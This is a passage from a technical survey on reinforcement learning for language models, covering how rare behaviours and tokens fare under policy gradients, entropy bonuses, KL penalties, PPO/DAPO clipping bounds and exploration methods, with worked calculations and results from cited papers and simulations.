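The optimum does not fully explain the "1" or "2" experiment. With equal rewards it would preserve the base model's ratio between the two answers, yet the ordinary runs lost one answer altogether, and it was not always the less likely one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rival account that concerns the updates. For a softmax policy trained by exact gradient steps on expected reward, the odds between two outcomes i and j change at the rate

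d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

where A is the advantage. This follows from the rule that a logit's expected change is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains faster, which increases its lead and makes its next gain larger still.

Suppose a common correct answer and a wrong answer each start at about 50%, and an equally correct but unusual answer starts at 1 in a million. Under this rule, the unusual answer falls to about 1 in 5 million by the time the common one reaches 99%. The optimum under a weak KL penalty would instead double the unusual answer's starting probability to 2 in a million, because the wrong answer's probability would be divided between the correct answers in proportion to their starting probabilities.

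The equation from Sinha and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimiser, entropy bonus or KL penalty. When all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds do not move. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the update to remove the factor p, does not change the odds between equally rewarded outcomes. A KL penalty gives the objective a unique optimum at which those odds match the reference model, so the drift cannot continue forever. But the corrective pull on a rare outcome is proportional to that outcome's probability, so it may have little effect in a training run of ordinary length.

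In one of their experiments, two endpoints in a small grid earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to the first and only 7 to the second. The optimal policy with an entropy bonus would take all 42 paths equally often, so the second endpoint would get one sixth of the visits. GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples went to the first, rather than five sixths.

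Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability. The expected change in a logit becomes r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k, which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes would end at 50% each, even if one began at 1 in a million. On HypoSpace, a benchmark that measures the share of valid hypotheses a model can produce, GRPO with this scaling found 44%, 90% and 61% in three domains, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% without it.

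These gains apply to outcomes that appear at least occasionally in training. The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group of rollouts, so an outcome that appears once in 16 rollouts gets an estimate of 1/16. The reward of a one-in-a-million behaviour is therefore multiplied by at most 16, when the exact correction would be a factor of a million. Sinha and colleagues also set a minimum for the estimated frequency to keep training stable, which lowers the maximum multiplier further. A target that makes probability proportional to reward is also unsuitable for most preference tuning. If the preferred behaviour earns 1 and a thousand mediocre ones earn 0.5 each, the preferred one ends with a probability of about 0.2%.

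### How an entropy bonus acts on a rare token

An entropy bonus also works through gradient steps, and these depend heavily on a token's current probability. Differentiating the entropy H of the next-token distribution with respect to the logit of token a gives

∂H/∂z_a = −p(a) · (ln p(a) + H)

The gradient is positive when the token's surprise, −ln p(a), is above the average H. The bonus thus raises the logits of the same tokens that a slightly higher temperature would make more likely, but the factor p(a) makes the increase very small for rare tokens. At H = 0.3, the gradient is 0.2 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 0.00001 for a token with a probability of one in a million. A reward lead of 1 also gives the rarer token only a tiny gradient, and a bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 increases that gradient by only about 1.4%.

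For the same rise in entropy, a higher temperature can make a rare token much more likely than an entropy bonus does. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a third has 1 in a million. Sampling at T = 1.585 changes the first two to 0.8 and 0.2, raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50, and makes the third token about 140 times as likely. If gradient steps on the entropy bonus bring the first two tokens to the same values, the third becomes only 1.33 times as likely. Nearly all of that increase comes from the fall in the top token's logit, which leaves a little more probability for every other token.

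The bonus also adds little probability to any single noise token, so in this calculation most of the added randomness goes to plausible alternatives. This helps if the preferred behaviour begins with a token that has a probability of 0.05, but barely helps if that probability is 1 in a million.

The calculation assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, but a real network computes all its logits from shared parameters. An update that shrinks every logit by the same factor raises entropy just as a higher temperature does, making rare tokens more likely whether they are useful or noise. How much noise appears in practice therefore has to be measured in training runs.

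### A lower bound on the search

None of these terms removes the need to sample the behaviour. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples required. The bound depends on the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model:

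C = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y

C is roughly the number of responses a trainer must draw from the reference model before a good one appears by chance. For the one-in-a-million behaviour with a reward lead of 1, C is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 998,000 at β = 0.05. A stronger penalty reduces C only because the optimal policy then produces the behaviour less often.

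The theorem applies to rewards with a range of 1. It leaves an algorithm two options in the worst case: either it requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, or the number of responses it samples is at least of the order of

min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C )

where d is the number of features that describe a response. At β = 0.05 with 8,000 features or more, the second term is the smallest for the one-in-a-million behaviour, and the bound is about 22,000 samples, up to a constant factor. This is well below C, so the theorem does not establish that a trainer must draw a million samples.

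The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good. The reference model rarely produces it, and so do other policies unless their parameters are close to the right ones. To find it, an algorithm can therefore either sample from the reference model about C times or search through parameter settings, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d.

The result assumes that every policy has the form π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β), normalised, where φ lists the features and θ is the vector that training adjusts. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The result also assumes that the optimal policy has this form, and that the algorithm can learn a response's features or request its reward only after sampling it from one of these policies. The framework therefore excludes clarifying questions that a developer writes by hand. It also excludes sampling at a higher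 temperature, unless the features include the model's own log-probability.

The bound is also for the worst case, and real tasks may be easier. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pre-trained models already covered good responses well on tasks of interest.

### Directed exploration and its computing cost

A trainer can try to do better by choosing the samples that would be most informative. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) first shows how slow learning can be without such a strategy. It analyses Online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, collects a preference for each pair and refits the policy. Even with only two possible responses, if the reference model rarely samples the better one, the policy can, with constant probability, stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is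 only 6 rounds at β = 0.05 but about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

Their alternative, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model. This pushes the policy towards responses that the reference model is less likely to produce. The preference data counteracts this push where comparisons have already gone against such responses. For the linear family of policies that Foster and colleagues study, XPO comes within ε of the optimum with a number of reward queries that is proportional to d²/ε² and does not depend on C.

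This works because feedback on a few unusual responses helps to predict the reward of others that share their features, including responses the model has never sampled. If every response had its own feature, d would equal the number of possible responses and the guarantee would be useless. The theory also requires that the family of policies contains the optimum and that the trainer can minimise the loss exactly.

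Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply XPO to a different problem, in which a model learns to produce its own most likely complete response and the reward is the log-probability it gives a response. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed must grow with a coverage coefficient, here the inverse probability of the most likely response, averaged over prompts. With XPO, the number of samples depends instead on the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to generalise from the responses tried so far to new ones. For linear softmax models with d-dimensional features, this coefficient is on the order of d, while the coverage coefficient can be exponential in d.

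Huang and colleagues assume that the most likely response is more probable than every other by a fixed factor, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the extrapolation coefficient is small. In the worst case that coefficient can be as large as a coverage coefficient, so the improvement depends on a favourable family of models. Their target is the most likely response to a prompt, which may have a tiny probability when it is long but, unlike a rare preferred behaviour, does not start out less likely than the alternatives. Their experiments do not test XPO. Xie and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment, in which XPO used less preference data to match DPO variants that do not explore deliberately.

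These savings are in feedback, not computation. XPO's extra term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only with policies from the linear family can be efficient in both feedback and running time, whatever its training loss. The proof relies on a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, even for randomised algorithms.

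Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids it by doing extra work at sampling time. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and requests rewards only when a pair's features differ enough from those already seen. It then uses rejection sampling, which discards most draws, to imitate a better policy. The number of reward queries does not depend on C, but the number of samples grows in proportion to C. Even after training, each response from the policy requires roughly C draws from the reference model, which is likely to be impractical for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

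The search needs far fewer samples if the behaviour consists of several moderately unlikely steps. A clarifying question that takes four successive choices, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a coverage coefficient of up to 10,000 for the whole response but only about 10 for any single token. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm for which the number of samples depends on the token-level coefficient. It must be able to restart generation from partial replies, and it requires the optimal policy to have a simple linear form at every token, which a simple reward on whole responses does not guarantee. The algorithm does not reduce the number of samples in this way when the behaviour depends on a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because the two coefficients are then the same.

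## Theory and its tests: how clipping limits the rise of rare tokens

Clipping limits how much training can learn from one set of rollouts. This matters for rare behaviour because, when the model finally asks a clarifying question and earns a high reward, clipping limits how much more likely the next update can make that question.

### The clipped objective

PPO and GRPO use each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, so the trainer keeps track of each token's probability ratio:

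r = probability under the policy being updated / probability at sampling time

With no limit, the trainer would maximise r·A for every token, where A is the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* replaces this with

L = min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

The clip function returns r when r lies between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. The original version uses the same ε for both bounds, usually 0.2.

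If a token has a positive advantage, L rises with r until r reaches 1 + ε_high. Beyond that, L is constant and its gradient is zero, so the token stops contributing to the update. This is a clip-high event. If the advantage is negative, L stops changing once r falls below 1 − ε_low, which is a clip-low event. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if updates on other replies have cut a rewarded token's probability to 0.7 times its original value, L still equals r·A and the gradient acts to raise the probability.

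Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping can't affect the first update on a batch, and a trainer that makes only one update per batch gains nothing from clip-higher. *DAPO* makes 16 updates per batch, each on a different 512 of its 8,192 responses. Because each response is used only once, the upper bound discards a token only if earlier updates on other responses have already pushed that token's ratio past the bound.

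Ratios do not always start at 1, because many systems sample with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this mismatch makes the ratio highly volatile for unlikely tokens. If the trainer divides by the sampling program's probabilities, a rare token's ratio can be outside the clipping bounds before any update.

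The usual clipping value, ε = 0.2, comes from tests on simulated robotics tasks rather than language. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared settings on seven of these tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 at ε = 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping it was −0.39, mainly because training made the policy worse than random on one task.

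### Why the bound is not a hard cap

Once a token's probability passes the upper bound, its own sample stops raising it, but clipping does not bring it back down. A large update can also carry the probability from just below the bound to well above it, and other samples can then raise it further.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that a ratio already out of bounds can move further out even though its own sample contributes nothing to the gradient. This happens if the gradient from the whole batch points in a direction that moves the ratio outward and the step is small enough. Other samples with similar gradients can cause this, and so can momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later updates. In a million samples from standard benchmarks (not language models), the gradient condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With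 ε at 0.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks.

In a language model, reinforcing clarifying questions on one prompt can similarly raise their probability on another prompt to more than 1.2 times its old value. Calculations that treat the bound as a limit on how fast a probability can rise are therefore useful for comparing settings, but they don't give the fastest possible rise.

### DAPO's argument for a looser upper bound

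Clipping lets a rare token gain only a little probability per batch. *DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens that both have a positive advantage. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the bound cannot stop it from becoming near certain. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83.

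Clip-higher sets ε_high to 0.28, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128. *DAPO* keeps the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, made much the same argument about PPO six years earlier and added that sampling compounds the problem. If one action is ten times rarer than another, the trainer samples it a tenth as often and can add only a tenth as much probability each time, so its expected gain is a hundred times smaller. Their example has three actions that earn 1, 0.5 and −50 and start with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Each sampled action's probability moves straight to its clipping bound. The best action's expected probability falls to 17.6% after one step and to about 0.1% after six, because raising the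 mediocre action's probability lowers the best action's.

Even without clipping, the plain policy gradient produces that hundredfold difference, because the expected logit change and the probability that it adds both shrink in proportion to the action's probability. Loosening the clipping bound therefore removes one limit on the rise of rare actions but leaves the underlying disadvantage in place.

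### What the looser bound buys

Suppose the trainer samples and rewards a token in every rollout step (one batch of rollouts and the updates on it), and the token's probability rises to the bound each time. After n steps, its probability is its starting probability times 1.2^n or 1.28^n, depending on the bound. The first two columns of figures below show how many steps it needs to reach 0.5. The last two add the expected wait for batches that contain the token. They use *DAPO*'s batch of 8,192 rollouts and assume, favourably, that every prompt calls for the behaviour.

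| Starting probability | Bound 1.2 | Bound 1.28 | Bound 1.2, with waiting | Bound 1.28, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47 | 35 | 50 | 37 |
| 1 in a million | 72 | 54 | about 790 | about 600 |

Clip-higher cuts the number of steps by about a quarter whatever the token's starting probability, which is useful for a behaviour that appears in most batches. When the token starts at one in a million, over 90% of the time is spent on batches that don't contain it, and a looser bound doesn't help a token that isn't sampled. The saving of 190 steps in that case comes mostly from shorter waits, because each time the token is sampled, it becomes slightly more likely to be sampled again.

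The estimated waiting times are optimistic because they are calculated as if the token's probability stayed constant until it was next sampled. Updates on batches that don't contain the token can lower its probability. The lower clipping bound doesn't prevent this, because clipping applies only to tokens in the rollouts.

Clipping applies to each token separately, so it restricts a behaviour much less when the behaviour depends on several moderately unlikely tokens than when it depends on one very rare token. The clarifying question, for example, might need four choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. All four can rise by a factor of 1.2 in the same rollout step, which doubles the probability of the sequence. The sequence reaches a probability of 0.5 after 12 steps, or 9 with the looser bound. A single token that starts at the same overall probability of 1 in 10,000 needs 47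 steps, or 35 with the looser bound.

Per rollout step, the looser bound gives a rare token at most 1.28/1.2, or about 1.07, times the probability it would otherwise have had. This is far less than the factor of 2.7 from sampling at T = 1.2 in the worked example. But temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, whereas clip-higher directly helps only those that appear in rewarded rollouts. Even so, a meaningless word in an otherwise correct solution gets the same extra room to rise as a good idea.

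### DAPO's own evidence

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on maths problems. Entropy collapsed with the standard clipping bounds, but clip-higher kept it well above that level, and the responses were more varied. In the final system, performance improved as entropy rose slowly, but excessively high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition.

*DAPO* also reports that tokens stopped by the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2. This fits the argument, but the bound partly guarantees it, because very likely tokens can't be stopped. A mean somewhat below 0.2 is also compatible with most of these tokens having a probability of several per cent, so it is little evidence about tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

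The effect on accuracy is estimated from a series of runs that add one technique at a time. Scores are the average percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a 30-question maths competition, over 32 attempts per question.

| Techniques so far | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + a graded penalty for excessive length | 41 |
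| + equal weight for every token in the loss | 42 |
| + discarding prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, the equivalent of 0.6 of a question. Adding the changes in a different order might have given it more or less credit. The largest gain, 8 points, came from using extra sampling to fill the batch with mixed groups. An average score is also a poor test of rare behaviour, because it can rise when the model becomes more reliable on questions it already solved half the time.

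*DAPO* reports that early in training the model almost never went back to check its earlier steps, and later it clearly did. This looks like a rare behaviour becoming common. But the evidence consists of sample responses, so we can't tell how rare the behaviour was at the start, or whether it would have spread without clip-higher.

### Which tokens the bound stops

Qi and colleagues tested the argument more directly and agree with the diagnosis. In their training runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, clipped tokens typically had probabilities below 0.15 and often occurred where the model was uncertain. In a separate run on a 4-billion-parameter model, the 50 tokens that the upper bound clipped most often were mainly digits, mathematical symbols and ordinary words such as "the", "Let", "Wait" and "Since", rather than noise. However, a list ranked by frequency favours common tokens, so it could miss thousands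 of different noise tokens that were each clipped only once or twice.

They then removed the bounds for tokens whose probability at sampling time was below 0.1, and kept the bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 for the rest. Removing both bounds made training substantially faster. Removing only the upper one, an extreme form of clip-higher, kept entropy high but did not speed up training significantly. Removing only the lower one sped up early learning considerably, but entropy then collapsed and the reward dropped.

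This result casts some doubt on *DAPO*'s explanation. If the upper bound were the main limit on useful rare tokens, removing it for just those tokens should have helped on its own. But the test measured average reward during training, which might barely change when a few rare behaviours become common.

Qi and colleagues argue for limiting updates by the change in a token's probability rather than by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Raising a token from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far out of bounds, but moves only 1% of the probability. Lowering a token from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within bounds, but moves 19%. If the change in probability were limited to 0.2, a token at 0.0001 could rise to about 0.2 within one rollout step. *BandPO* (2026) also makes the bounds depend on a token's probability.

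### Why clipping changes entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how each bound affects entropy. Let s(a) = −ln p(a) − H be a token's excess surprise. For a small step of the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is roughly

ΔH ≈ c · ( E[A·s] + P(clip-low)·E[|A|·s | clip-low] − P(clip-high)·E[A·s | clip-high] )

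where c is a positive constant and the averages are over tokens from the current policy. The first term is what would happen without clipping, and the other two correct for the updates that clipping cancels.

A clip-high event cancels an increase in a token's probability. If the token was unlikely, the increase would have spread the distribution out, so cancelling it lowers entropy. A clip-low event cancels a decrease, which for an unlikely token would have narrowed the distribution, so cancelling it raises entropy.

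This depends on the stopped tokens being more surprising than average, which isn't true of every distribution. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The average surprise is 3.1, and the leading token's is 0.9. That token can reach the upper bound of 0.48, and clipping it there keeps entropy up. If all tokens are equally likely, every excess surprise is zero and clipping has no first-order effect on entropy.

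Park and colleagues therefore assume a heavy head, meaning that one token has nearly all the probability. That token's probability can't rise enough to reach the upper bound, and a small step doesn't lower it enough to reach the lower one. Clipping can then affect only the tail, where every token is more surprising than average. They checked the assumption on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GSM8K. The top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. For Llama3-70B-Instruct, before any such training, the share was between 66% and 82%, depending on the dataset.

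The proof requires the top token to have a higher probability than that, about 98.6% with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a small step size. Before training, the 3B model's top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions. The remaining positions include the uncertain ones, where Qi and colleagues found that clipping often acts. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect when one token is nearly certain, and experiments have to show whether it holds elsewhere.

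### How the result fits with clip-higher

Clip-high is the event in which the upper bound stops an update, and clip-higher is a setting that raises the upper bound so that this happens less often. The title of Park and colleagues' paper states that clip-high decreases entropy, which is consistent with the claim in *DAPO* that clip-higher increases it, despite the similar names.

| Change in setting | Effect on clipping | Effect on entropy |
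|---|---|---|
| Larger ε_high (clip-higher) | Fewer clip-high events | Higher |
| Smaller ε_high | More clip-high events | Lower |
| Larger ε_low | Fewer clip-low events | Lower |
| Smaller ε_low | More clip-low events | Higher |

The two papers also agree that loosening the lower bound risks collapse. *DAPO* does not loosen it for that reason, and Qi and colleagues saw a collapse when they removed it for unlikely tokens. Park and colleagues add a second way to keep entropy up, which is to tighten the lower bound. This protects an unlikely token that appears in a failed reply, but doesn't make it any more likely than it was.

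### Random rewards and matched updates

To separate the effects of clipping and learning, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rewards decided by a coin flip. Random rewards favour no token over another, so the first term of the formula is zero and any trend in entropy should come from clipping. Entropy fell when both clipping bounds were 0.2, but rose when the upper bound was removed and the lower one kept. Entropy also fell under symmetric clipping in small Llama and OLMo models.

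Equal values of ε might tend to lower entropy because a token that rises to the upper bound once and falls to the lower bound once ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its original probability. With *DAPO*'s bounds, it ends at 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.02 times. An unlikely token that is reinforced as often as it is penalised would slowly become less likely under the standard setting and keep roughly the same probability under clip-higher.

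As a control, the researchers repeated the test on a model with random weights, whose next-token distribution is almost uniform. Clipping almost never happened with bounds of 0.2, so they tightened the bounds to 0.02. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by only about 0.00005, as the theory predicts for a model that doesn't concentrate probability on a few tokens.

The theory leaves out shared parameters and momentum. To include them, Park and colleagues copied the complete training state of Qwen2.5-3B after one ordinary update, then made the second update with neither bound, the lower bound alone, the upper bound alone, or both. They used real rewards and repeated the comparison for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch. On average, adding the lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and adding the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. Because the runs differed only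 in their clipping bounds, this is the strongest evidence that the mechanism operates in real training.

The upper clipping bound is only part of the cause of entropy collapse. With real rewards, entropy fell during training even without the bound, though more slowly. Learning to avoid wrong answers also narrows the distribution, whatever the clipping setting.

### Does the extra entropy produce more successes?

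Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *DAPO*'s maths problems, with three runs per setting, and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems. Pass@32 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper bound | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower bound | 50.2% | 35.6% |

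Without the upper bound, the model solved more questions at least once and was about as accurate on average. The standard deviation across runs was about 2.7 points for the first two settings, so the 5-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Pass@32 rose from 26% to 38% on AIME 2024 but did not improve on MATH-500, the easiest of the four sets.

The result looks more modest in the learning curves, where pass@32 tended to decline during training and the settings with higher entropy slowed the decline. Removing the upper bound thus mostly preserved successes that the model could already produce. Removing the bound is also a much bigger change than raising it from 1.2 to 1.28.

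Pass@32 is also poorly suited to measuring behaviour as rare as that considered here. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 32 attempts, and doubling its probability would raise that to 0.6%. Pass@32 mainly reflects solutions with a success rate of around 1% or more, which ordinary sampling already produces and training can therefore reinforce.

In a further sweep, the researchers trained the 3B model on GSM8K with 15 combinations of the two bounds. Settings with higher entropy had higher pass@32, while average accuracy showed no clear trend with entropy. Entropy was sensitive to the lower bound. It stayed manageable at ε_low = 0.15 but exploded at 0.1 with each of the three upper bounds.

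## Simulations in which the best token is known

Developers training a real model seldom know which token would be best at a given position. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the best token and its starting probability, and can track that probability exactly through every update. Simulations can therefore show what happens to rare tokens over long runs with random sampling, which formulas for the average change in a single step cannot.

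### A vocabulary from a translation model

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated a softmax over 30,715 tokens, each with its own logit. They took the starting logits from a trained translation model so that the distributions had a realistic shape. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. The simulation repeatedly sampled from the distribution and updated the logits with REINFORCE for up to a million steps, which the researchers estimated was roughly the length of real training.

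Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps. Learning was this slow even though the rewards contained no noise and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value for translation models.

The policy-gradient formula predicts a faster rise than the simulation showed. At a learning rate of 0.1, a best token that starts at 1% against a single rival with half its reward should reach 50% in about 540 steps, or about 50,000 if it starts at 0.01%. Tokens in third or fourth place probably often started above 1%, so the simulation was much slower than its stated settings imply. The finding that a better starting rank helps is therefore more trustworthy than the step counts.

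While the best token's probability stalled, the distribution narrowed around tokens that were already likely, and entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. As a control, they gave every token a reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn. A single update still lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 and was far more likely to raise the top token's probability than to lower it.

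A two-token case shows why most updates go that way. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and every sample earns a reward of 1, nine updates in ten slightly widen the gap between their logits, and the other narrows it by nine times as much. The average change is zero, but a short run may never sample the unlikely token. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the group's mean reward.

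Choshen and colleagues then trained a real German–English translation model with a reward based on BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. It rose to 30.72 with a constant reward, so they suspected that much of the gain came from the model's output distribution becoming more peaked rather than from the reward. Where the model's first choice differed from the human translation, the human translator's token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. After training, more of the human translators' tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change in the rest of the top ten.

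### The reply from further translation runs

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested this suspicion by varying the sampling temperature and the reward. They trained one model on text it had already learned from, and another on an unfamiliar kind of text. The table gives BLEU and, in brackets, the relative increase in the top token's average probability.

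| Training | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| T = 0.8 | 34.26 (30%) | 23.82 (95%) |
| T = 1 | 34.24 (25%) | 22.62 (89%) |
| T = 1.2 | 34.15 (17%) | 21.58 (79%) |
| Constant reward | 34.13 (1%) | 20.35 (115%) |

On unfamiliar text, the constant reward made the distribution narrower than any of the three temperatures did, but BLEU did not improve. A narrower distribution alone therefore can't explain the gains from a real reward. On familiar text the model had little left to learn, which may be why a constant reward had seemed to work as well as a real one.

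Less exploration gave better results on unfamiliar text, where BLEU was 2.2 points higher at T = 0.8 than at T = 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the text. The reward may also have contributed, because BLEU is never negative. Without a baseline, the update therefore reinforces poor translations too, and a higher temperature produces more of them. When the researchers subtracted the average reward, BLEU rose to 24.5 at T = 1 and varied little with temperature (24.9 at T = 0.95 and 24.5 at T = 1.05), but this range of temperatures is much narrower than 0.8 to 1.2.

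They also counted how often reference tokens appeared at each rank before and after training on familiar text. Training at a higher temperature moved more of them out of the lowest rank, which contradicts the claim that unlikely tokens can't rise in rank. But this did not improve the translations, since BLEU was no higher at T = 1.2 than at T = 1.

### Three actions at four temperatures

Yao and colleagues repeated their three-action simulation at training temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 20. They plot the results without drawing a conclusion, and their advice to train at a higher temperature is based on another study. All their runs on real models used T = 1.

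Suppose a simulation has three actions, with probabilities of 60% for a mediocre one, 39% for a worthless one and 1% for the best one. The best action's probability rises to 6.7% at T = 2, 19% at T = 5 and 29% at T = 20. Because there are only three actions, the best one gets nearly a third of the samples even at an extreme temperature. In the earlier worked example, which has 100,000 noise tokens, 81% of samples are noise at T = 2. A three-action simulation can therefore show the benefit of a higher temperature but not its main drawback, that most samples can become noise.

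### Correct tokens that the batch misses

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. They drew between 4 and 51,200 samples per update and trained for 1,000 updates. With the larger of the starting logits they describe, the correct tokens have a combined probability of about 63%, but each has a probability of only about 1 in 16,000.

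Some correct tokens lost probability when each update used few samples, but all of them gained probability when it used very many. Each correct token appears about three times in a batch of 51,200 samples, and in about one in a thousand batches of 16. Raising the probability of every correct token thus took more samples per update than the inverse of each token's probability.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of simulation to track which correct tokens kept their probability. The total probability of a correct token rose at every group size, but intermediate sizes concentrated it on the fewest tokens. Very small groups often contain only correct or only incorrect tokens, so they produce no update, while very large groups include most of the correct tokens. Intermediate groups produce frequent updates that leave out the rare correct tokens.

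If a rare correct behaviour has probability τ and correct answers as a whole have probability μ, the chance that a group of N samples produces an update without containing the behaviour is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For τ = 1 in 10,000 and μ = one half, this gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.8% |
| 512 | 95% |
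| 10,000 | 37% |
| 51,200 | 0.6% |

If sampling at T = 1.2 made the behaviour 2.7 times as likely, as it did for the preferred token in the worked example, the figure for a group of 16 would fall only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated GRPO with three correct outputs. When all outputs started with equal probability, whichever correct one happened to be sampled more often gained a lead, and further training amplified it until the other two had almost disappeared. Exact gradients would have kept the three equally likely, so the collapse came from sampling noise.

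### A weak KL penalty in a model with 27 sequences

Collapse can also occur without sampling noise. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studied sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid and earn a reward of 1. The base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every probability and gradient exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

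The target is the base model with the invalid sequences removed and the other probabilities rescaled. An unrestricted policy approaches this target as the KL coefficient β approaches zero. The trained policy, however, is a bigram model, so the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Once the second token is fixed, the first has no effect on the third, so the policy can't match the target.

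| β | Entropy over sequences | Probability of the most likely sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

The target has an entropy of about 2.0. As the penalty weakened, the share of valid sequences rose to nearly 100%, but the policy achieved this by repeating a single token three times. The six valid sequences that do not repeat one token have a combined probability of about 49% in the target and almost none in the trained policy. Dymetman measured the distance from the target by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The trained policy ended about 0.67 from the target, although another bigram policy came within 0.37. Eight random base models showed the same pattern.

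This loss of variety brought a gain in accuracy. Dymetman also computed the bigram policy that best covers the target, measured by the KL divergence from the target to the policy, and its outputs were valid only 39% of the time. A model that can't represent the target may be unable to be both accurate and varied.

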